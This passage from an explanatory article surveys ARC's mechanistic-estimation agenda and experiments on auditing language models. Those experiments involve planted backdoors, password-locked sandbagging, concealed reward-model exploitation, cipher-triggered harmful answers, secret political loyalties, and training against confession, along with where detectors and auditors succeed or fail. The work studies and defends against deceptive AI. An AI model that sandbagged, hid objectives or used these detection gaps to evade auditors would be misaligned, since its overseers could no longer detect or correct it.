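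Obfuscated circuits are compatible with the conjecture. If somebody obfuscated a readable program, π could contain the program, an explanation of it and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier could then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same circuit. A short explanation therefore exists, but an inspector who has only the circuit may have no efficient way to find it. The conjecture concerns only whether explanations exist, while ARC's case for watching training depends on the riskier assumption that they can be found.

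Reversible circuits also bear little resemblance to neural networks. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes using wide networks with random weights instead. Calling something a coincidence requires knowing what to expect by chance, which is easiest when a network's outputs are nearly independent. The paper shows that the outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies, averages zero on inputs drawn from a bell curve. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only if it is shifted down.

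Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, finds the principle dubious but somewhat plausible. The most worrying potential counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. When Matolcsi wrote in 2025, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone had missed a simple reason for it. Matolcsi called this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda. ARC accepts that it might have to change direction if its own conjecture proved false.

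### Counting prime factors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations for use in its mechanistic estimators, which must not rely on the assumption that unseen outputs resemble seen ones. To illustrate how these estimators differ from sampling, ARC asks for the average score of all the whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1.

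Suppose you check 1,000 of them and find 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, a surplus of 40. When you sample, you assume the numbers you checked are representative, so you estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04.

A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that scores of +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The 1,000 results therefore leave its estimate for every other number at zero. Only the surplus of 40 contributes to the total, so the estimated average is 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The estimator may randomly choose which numbers to check, but it must not assume that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

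If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. An estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by 0.03. ARC's essay notes that the independence assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis limits how fast the surplus can grow. That is enough for this estimate, but it does not show that the scores of neighbouring numbers are unrelated.

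The method would fail badly if its starting argument were wrong. If 70 per cent of the numbers scored +1, sampling would soon reveal the bias, while the mechanistic estimate would stay close to zero. ARC answers that such a bias would have a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has measured its progress against sampling. The matching sampling principle, as the Alignment Research Center states it, concerns a network with weights θ that receives two inputs, a context *c* and a random input *x*. The task is to estimate the network's average output over *x* for a given *c*. The principle says that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

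1. The estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε<sup>2</sup> inputs.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the network's output. This is the error that sampling 1/ε<sup>2</sup> inputs would give.
3. The estimator is mechanistic.

For ε = 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network would take, and it must be at least as accurate as their average. The context prevents π from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one question about the network. With a huge number of possible contexts, π does not have room for all the answers and has to describe the network's structure. The third condition keeps the principle from being fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

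ARC's intuition is that an estimator can account for anything sampling would reveal by combining knowledge of structure with direct checking of cases. Suppose a rough argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. If the gap arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, π should describe the reuse. Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits and be 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. A deviation that small could easily be chance, so π should state only that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator should check the combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it assumes that the rest are evenly split, and its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

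Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to catch a backdoor. Ten thousand random inputs will almost certainly miss a trigger that appears once in a billion, and an estimator that was only as accurate could miss it too. The principle doesn't guarantee better accuracy, but ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do far better on networks with a lot of structure, which it believes trained networks have. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to see a single case. An estimator that uses this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them.

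### Advice from the training run

In 2026 Christiano described ARC's estimators as a family, *G<sub>m</sub>*(*X*|π), where *X* is the quantity to estimate, *m* is the amount of computation allowed and π is the advice. In the prime-factor example, *X* is the average score, *m* is enough computation to check 1,000 numbers, and π is empty. The estimator should also need no advice for a network with random weights. For a trained network, π has to describe the structure that training created in it.

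Christiano hopes that for a network with a trillion parameters, one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters would be enough for typical questions. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to write down might need another *n* bits of advice. Details that follow no pattern do not belong in π, and the estimator handles them by using more of *m*.

As stated so far, the principle is only that a good π exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds how to get one, and formalizes the idea of searching for the explanation alongside the model. For every training algorithm *T* that turns a random seed into a network, there should be an explaining algorithm *E* that turns the same seed into π, in at most a constant multiple of the time. If *E* took exactly as long as *T*, the explanation would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. *T*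 and the seed are enough to repeat the whole run, so *E* in effect works from a complete training record.

The training record can contain information that the finished network does not reveal, even when nobody has obfuscated anything. Suppose a developer generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If the averages follow a bell curve, the highest will be nearly five standard deviations above the mean. The chosen network's weights may contain no reason for this, because it was just the luckiest. Someone who watched the selection could describe it in π, but could not prove from the weights that it happened. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the estimator would have to trust such advice. That is reasonable for a developer explaining its own training runs, but much less so for a buyer who gets the advice from a supplier.

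The principle also allows *E* to be different for each *T*. If the training data contains an obfuscated program whose key only an outsider knows, an *E* with that key built in could satisfy the principle, but the developer could not write it. A proof of the principle would therefore not necessarily give developers a method they could use.

### Results on random networks

ARC's strongest result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Their algorithm estimates a given network's average output from its weights, without running the network.

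A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it receives two independent inputs, *a* and *b*, from a standard bell curve, calculates 3*a* + 4*b*, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, because 3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup> = 5<sup>2</sup>. A standard formula gives the average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating it from 1,000 samples would typically give an error of about 0.09.

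The next layer is harder because half of the first layer's outputs are 0, so the outputs no longer follow a bell curve. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many of these outputs with random weights, so the sums roughly follow a bell curve again, and follow it more closely in wider networks.

The algorithm tracks the remaining differences using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a maximum order *K*. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n<sup>K</sup>* as the width *n* grows, so with *K* = 3, doubling the width of an already wide network cuts the error about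 eightfold. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth, the best version of their method reaches a given accuracy in time proportional to *n*/ε<sup>2</sup>, compared with *n*<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies only when the required error is small enough. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best methods were more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, by about 1,000 times with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. They also often took longer to run than sampling, although Wu and colleagues think better programming could fix this.

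The theory affected the design. The covariance between two neurons shrinks as the network widens, but each neuron's variance does not, so a formula that treats both the same way leaves a large error. When Wu and colleagues removed their correction for this, along with one other adjustment, the error stopped shrinking with width.

In the experiment most relevant to safety, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of around two in a million, their typical error was less than 30 per cent, whereas that many samples would almost always miss the event. This is a real advantage over sampling, but these rare events were ordinary extremes of a random network, not behaviour that someone had hidden or that training had selected the weights to produce.

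The estimates can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used similar methods on other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method that alternates between performing one step of a calculation exactly and simplifying the result to keep it from growing too large. One application is estimating the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum over every way of choosing one entry from each row and column.

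### The estimation contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Contestants could use any method, and the organizers counted arithmetic operations so that faster computers gave no advantage.

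The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Cumulant methods struggled because small errors from all 32 layers add up, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries. In networks with this kind of random weights, later layers neither reduce nor magnify an error in the estimated averages. The gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the method was also unstable. Simpler methods that tracked only averages and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling.

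Some contestants combined the two approaches, using a mechanistic estimate to cancel part of the random noise in a sample. One team more than doubled its accuracy this way. The leaders of Phase 1 submitted far more accurate entries than any in the survey but had published nothing about their methods. The survey therefore shows where the known cumulant methods fail, but not whether a better mechanistic method exists.

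The organisers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of these methods depends on depth divided by width. That ratio fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, which is also the ratio for the four-layer networks on which their methods had beaten sampling. At least one Phase 2 team built its entry on third-order cumulants and came close to the accuracy of the public leaders in September.

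Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and AIcrowd ranks the final entries on networks that contestants have not seen. The final results do not appear to be public yet.

### From random weights to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a method for updating the advice each time training changes the weights. ARC has part of the base case and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

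The present algorithm fails on trained networks because it ignores high-order cumulants. These are small in a random network, but training can make a few of them important, and the advice would have to specify which ones the estimator should track. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder that the existing methods can handle. They think identifying the structured part of a trained or adversarially designed network will probably require access to the process that produced the weights.

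The closest thing to a worked example is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights on that layer's outputs. In 2025 ARC found that a polynomial could closely approximate this network and that the polynomial's coefficients could serve as the advice. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the accuracy required, the coefficients fit within the permitted length of π. ARC believed that an algorithm could learn them in parallel with training. To get the average output, the estimator must then sum an infinite series built from the coefficients, and ARC had only partly worked out how to do this efficiently.

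This case is very different from a language model, and in 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still lacked a non-trivial example that it fully understood. Its blog listed no later result in mid-November. ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression, perhaps a description of a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. But ARC doubts that this is quite right. For example, if a model first put its weights through a function that is hard to reverse, the important structure might be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

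The results on random networks therefore support the idea that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling. But they provide little evidence about whether explanations can keep up with training, because those experiments required no advice and so none had to be found.

### Facts that a model learns from its data

Matolcsi's greatest worry about finding explanations was what ARC calls empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president. Nothing inside the network explains why he did, so an explanation of the network has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But an explanation would be useless for detecting deception if it could also include as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever asked to. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which regularities could be included this way.

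An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 came to agree that every realistic application would face this problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

In 2026 Christiano answered that ARC's position had changed. ARC had previously expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, but it now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess model 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to derive that figure more accurately than someone could by playing a number of games.

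On this view, brute facts are necessary only when the inputs come from an unknown source. The Alignment Research Center gives a simple example where learning about the source is separate from analysing the model. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. Developers can estimate the centre from examples, then use the network's weights to calculate its average output over that curve. This is somewhat more accurate than running the same examples through the network and averaging the outputs.

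For real data, Christiano wants to find the simplest facts from which the model's performance follows. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, because stating it requires describing the model. Someone searching for simple facts should therefore accept the pairing of the names without further explanation, but look for an explanation of the good behaviour.

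This lets ARC decide which facts are brute without having to list them. It is less clear whether it would expose a schemer. A sceptical commenter in the earlier discussion pointed out that ordinary training also seems to favour simplicity, and that this does not rule out scheming. The search would have to uncover the scheme even if it made no difference to the model's performance in training. Christiano expects that deriving the performance from simpler facts will require explaining the model's planning, memory and inference, which is where a scheme would be. He thinks ARC could test this fairly quickly once it can explain networks that do purely computational tasks.

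### Explaining more than the model knows

An explanation can also go too deep. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But a search that rewarded such connections might run out of time rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached anything relevant to deception. It might also use up its time on the model's own psychology, which could be full of patterns that the model itself has not learned. In 2025 ARC planned to give the search a fixed share of the training budget, and Matolcsi considered directing that share to the right questions a crucial unsolved problem.

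ARC had considered working backwards from a reliable but slow detector of catastrophes, so that the search for explanations would cover only what was relevant to the detector's output. Matolcsi knew of no plan for doing this.

Christiano replies that ARC no longer needs to choose what to explain. In the 2025 plan, the explanation answered particular questions, such as why a model never triggers the detector, whereas in the 2026 plan, π describes all the structure that the model acquires in training. That structure would include the physics of gravity only if the model had learned it. The estimator would use its computing budget to handle unimportant details that have no structure.

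ARC still faces a version of the problem when choosing which facts about the world to learn. It would like to learn roughly what the model learns, by using a similar training method. Christiano acknowledges that these changes make the agenda look much more ambitious. ARC no longer needs to decide what to prioritize, a question it had no answer to, but it now needs an exhaustive account of a trained network, which nobody has produced for any network of interest.

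### Starting with pretraining

Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next word of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining, and later for particular tasks. An explanation developed alongside the model has to start during pretraining, when there is no diamond to protect and no catastrophe to rule out. According to Matolcsi, ARC's plan in 2025 was to explain why the model predicts text well, in terms general enough to adapt later to any behaviour of interest. This is possible in principle, since the model's own general abilities can be adapted in the same way, but Matolcsi found the prospect daunting.

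Christiano's idea of building one explanation for the whole model during training fits pretraining better than the older plan, because nobody has to know the later questions in advance. It also commits ARC to explaining everything a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

Matolcsi raised a further problem for any method that depends on watching training. Suppose ARC takes a finished method to an AI company that is still building on a base model from several years earlier. No explaining algorithm ran during the training that gave that model most of its knowledge. Matolcsi believed ARC would accept that this could be fatal, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. If the company had kept a complete training record, it could instead repeat the original run with the explaining algorithm alongside, but it would still have to pay for pretraining again.

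### Tools and other agents

A model that uses a Python interpreter, a search engine or human helpers succeeds partly because of things outside its weights. Matolcsi asked what an explanation of its success should contain, since it cannot include everything about the internet or human nature. ARC answered in 2025 that the explanation needs to contain only as much information as the model has. But this seemed to Matolcsi to explain why the model *expects* to succeed, whereas ARC wanted to explain why it does.

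Christiano replied that the goal is still to explain the actual success, and the explanation should include facts about the tools. One such fact might be that typing a sum into the calculator gives the right answer. ARC would learn these facts as models do, by training a flexible representation to make predictions. He argued that if ARC learned everything about the environment needed to predict how well the model performs, it would know at least as much relevant information as the model could have learned. He said he felt good about this area, though it had received less attention than the others. He expected that if ARC failed here, it would probably also have failed to explain networks in a fully specified environment such as a Python interpreter.

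People and other AI systems make the problem harder, because explanations of what they do will often need to refer to their goals. Even if you know nothing about a supermarket's deliveries, you expect to find food there because the staff are competent and their job is to stack the shelves. But "the AI system wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent" explains the pictures whether the system guards the diamond or fakes them. The same difficulty arises when the system hires people or builds another AI system to do the work.

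Christiano agrees with Matolcsi about the last case. An aligned system might fail to align the systems it builds, just as it might fail at any other difficult task, and ARC's agenda doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. ARC would offer its techniques to AI researchers just as it offers them to human researchers.

Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but no longer followed the work closely enough to continue the argument.

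### The odds

Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real data, and answer questions about behaviour that can't be answered by sampling. He gives the extension to real data less than even odds on its own.

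He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Counting some smaller benefits as well, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

Matolcsi puts the ambitious agenda's chance of success at about zero, while admitting that this might sound overconfident. Colleagues at ARC usually estimated 10 to 20 per cent. Matolcsi explained that, with so much at stake, even a small chance would have been a reason to stay there. Matolcsi saw a decent chance that the research would produce a useful practical technique, and would have more hope for the larger plan if one method could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

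These figures are personal judgements, unsupported by calculation. Both men expect the full plan to fail, but they disagree about whether its chance of success is large enough to justify the effort. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

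## What experiments show about access to training

Nobody can test ARC's full proposal yet, because no algorithm turns a training record into the kind of explanation ARC wants. Researchers have tested simpler uses of the same information. In a typical study, they plant an odd behaviour in a language model, give an investigator (a person or an AI agent) some part of the model or its training record, and count how often the investigator finds the behaviour. Most investigators get little beyond the finished model, and only a few get the training data.

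### Anomaly detectors

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose fine-tuned two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to have quirks. The models learned to answer correctly when a question came with a name like Alice, but to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it came with a name like Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

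The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. Johnston and colleagues then tested whether the detectors would flag the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names of both kinds. An earlier version had only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. The defenders had the finished weights and a trusted part of the training data, but no examples of the faulty behaviour.

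Many of the detectors measured how far the model's internal activations on a new question were from those on the trusted questions. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, or used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often recognise. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

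The best type of detector averaged about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that could also analyse all the unlabelled test questions together reached 0.94 and 0.79. Results varied widely between tasks. On addition, at least one detector scored 1.0 for each model. On city populations, the detectors averaged 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, although Llama had learned the quirk. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and switching methods rarely helped, because detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them when more is at stake.

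Hugo Lyons Keenan and colleagues got much better results from similar access in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their method repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and checks whether its errors on a new input rise and fall together with its errors on trusted examples. If they don't, the model is probably handling the new input differently from the trusted examples.

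The researchers tested three kinds of backdoor in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The first was triggered by a fixed phrase, and the second by a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. For the third, they trained the model to make its activations on triggers resemble its ordinary activations. The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every case. On the third backdoor it was 1.00, while detectors based on activations scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

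This is good evidence that a defender can sometimes do very well without a training record. However, the method worked less well when backdoors were less deeply ingrained. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5, it scored 0.93 on image classifiers when 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, but only 0.63 when 0.1 per cent was.

### Auditing games

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Samuel Marks and others had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal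 the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model.

The game cannot show how much the training data helped, because every team that had the data also had the weights. Four teams are also too few to rule out chance. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would have had a one in four chance of falling on the team with the least access.

The UK AI Security Institute changed one team's access from stage to stage instead of giving different teams different access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models. Two of the models deliberately did worse on tests than they could (sandbagging) unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

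In the first stage, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. In the second stage, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly. The team had no training record in either stage.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only needs to know how capable a model is could still use this method, without finding out whether the model was hiding anything.

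### Audits by AI agents

AI agents can repeat an audit many times, which makes comparisons more reliable than those from a game with a few human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for this purpose by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods.

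An agent with only a chat interface found the hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The most successful tool raised this to 58 per cent by having another model write the openings of many texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the suspect model's activations did less well, helping somewhat with the easiest group of models but slightly reducing the success rate on those that had received the more effective training against confessing.

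How a model was trained mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest. The text-continuation tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, apparently because it prompted them to produce text like their training data. In another case, a tool made a model write messages from imaginary users. The users claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

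An auditor without the training data can therefore sometimes recover part of it from the finished model. Recovery worked much less well on models trained on example conversations, where a copy of the data might be more useful. None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, but Sheshadri and colleagues have released it, so other researchers could compare audits with and without it.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured what the training data adds. They consider companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer can use this service to remove a model's safeguards, even with data in which each example looks harmless. The company has the dataset and the model from before and after fine-tuning.

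The researchers made eight models using known attacks and five using harmless data. For each set of tools, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 audited every model 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows how often the agent detected an attack at a score threshold that allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of audits of the harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected | AUROC |
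|---|---|---|
| Questions to both versions of the model | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| The data and questions | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The data, questions and a safety test that the agent could adapt | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All the tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Questions alone almost never exposed an attack, because most compromised models behaved well unless a request had a particular form. One model gave harmful answers only to requests written in a secret cipher. An agent with the training data could read a few examples, work out the cipher and use it to question the model. The data was therefore most useful for showing the agent how to test the finished model.

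The exact percentages are sensitive to individual results, because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 per cent limit on false alarms allows just one. Removing the agent's ability to run Python code cut its detection rate from 56.2 to 4.2 per cent at this limit, but only from 60.1 to 59.5 per cent at a 5 per cent limit. The AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold, was also much higher with the training data than with questions alone.

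More effort with the same access also helped. Egler and colleagues had one agent review ten separate audits that used only the data and questions. With no false alarms allowed, this raised the detection rate from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent. Comparing levels of access can therefore be misleading if the auditors don't use their access effectively. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes a systematic way to measure such trade-offs, but leaves access to weights and training data for future work. In its experiment on detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit of seeing a model's internals came from the last hidden layer.

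The value of training data also depends on whether an auditor can recognise what is wrong with it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models that secretly favoured a particular politician. Auditors who could only query the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. A language model that read 100 random training conversations did better. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most suspicious were poisoned, compared with one of three when 3.1 per cent of the data was poisoned.

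These counts are tiny, and a sample of 100 conversations would probably contain no poisoned ones if they made up only one in 1,000. Reading more of the data would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with poison that looks innocent. In Egler and colleagues' tests, the attack that agents missed most often was hidden in sequences of numbers written by a misaligned model. The data in Draganov and colleagues' experiments also looked harmless to every filter they tried.

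### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A contestant solved Jane Street's first puzzle by comparing the altered model's weights with the original's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare activations instead. Their defender has the starting model and the fine-tuned one, but not the training data or the weights from intermediate training steps.

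They ran both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, subtracted one model's activations from the other's on the first few tokens, and averaged the differences. They then translated the average into words. For one model, which had acquired a preference for cats from data consisting only of numbers, the words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". They also added a scaled-up version of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which made the text resemble its fine-tuning data.

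Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what 33 models had been fine-tuned for. The agent, which could also ask the models five questions, identified the broad purpose 91 per cent of the time. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the comparison identified it 39 per cent of the time. The agent with the comparison gave a detailed and largely correct description in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without it.

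Minder and colleagues treat this success mainly as a warning about test cases. All the models had undergone narrow fine-tuning, on a single subject or task. When every example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking whatever the text is about, and this constant bias is easy to detect. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Ordinary training for conversation left little or no trace. A method that finds planted behaviours easily may therefore fail on behaviours that a model acquires during broad training.

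Better comparison methods may work even when the trace is less obvious. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes one that compares the two models' predictions of the next word, including words to which both assign a low probability. Comparison can also find differences that nobody planted. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports undocumented changes between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini. For example, 0.7 per cent of answers contained a table in one release and 13.9 per cent in the other. A change in formatting is visible in ordinary answers, though, so it is much easier to find than behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger.

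Some apparent differences come from the method of analysis. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which researchers knew exactly what two models had in common. Shared features seemed to differ from those exclusive to one model when the analysis used 1,024 features to represent 700 underlying factors, but not when it used 4,096 to represent 450.

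### Predicting behaviour from the training data

If training data determines what a model learns, a developer may be able to predict bad behaviour before training starts. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such predictions for data that shifts a model's preferences without appearing to. They removed every example that seemed related to the preference, so keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found nothing. Their defender had access to the dataset and the starting model.

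Their method runs the starting model on the training examples and averages its activations. It then adds this average to the model's activations while the model answers questions such as "What is your favourite animal?". This is meant to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. The method took roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of answers from one model, Qwen3-14B, that named the favoured subject.

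| Favoured subject | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The one for Reagan had the right direction but was far too small, though it might still be enough to make a developer investigate. The prediction for New York had the wrong direction, as fine-tuning on the biased data reduced the model's preference for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced it even more, to 0.8 per cent, so the biased data favoured New York by comparison. The method seems to have detected the bias in the data but missed a much larger effect of fine-tuning in general.

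Wang and colleagues also tried adding the average at a range of strengths and reported the best result. A developer who had not yet trained the model might not know which strength to use. The test was also easier because every example in the biased datasets came from a biased source. The researchers leave mixtures of biased and ordinary data to future work.

A similar approach can identify which examples to remove. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an experiment on a model that misbehaved on unrelated questions because it had been trained on a mixture of secure and insecure code. Researchers removed the half of the data most closely associated with "toxic" features in the model's activations. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than when they removed the same amount at random. Asking a language model to pick out the bad examples worked about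 as well, so looking at the internals added little in this case.

Few studies use the weights saved during training, although ARC's plan depends on watching how they change. One exception, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), uses versions of OLMo 3, an open model, saved at different points in pretraining. It extracts activation patterns that correspond to character traits from these versions. Patterns from early versions still changed the finished model's behaviour when researchers added them to its activations. This suggests that a record of only the final stages of training would not show where some traits came from. The study doesn't test whether the saved versions help detect a hidden behaviour.

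### Training a model to be readable

A developer who controls training can also try to make the finished model easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

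The models learned to predict Python code. To see how they worked, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it with the rest frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

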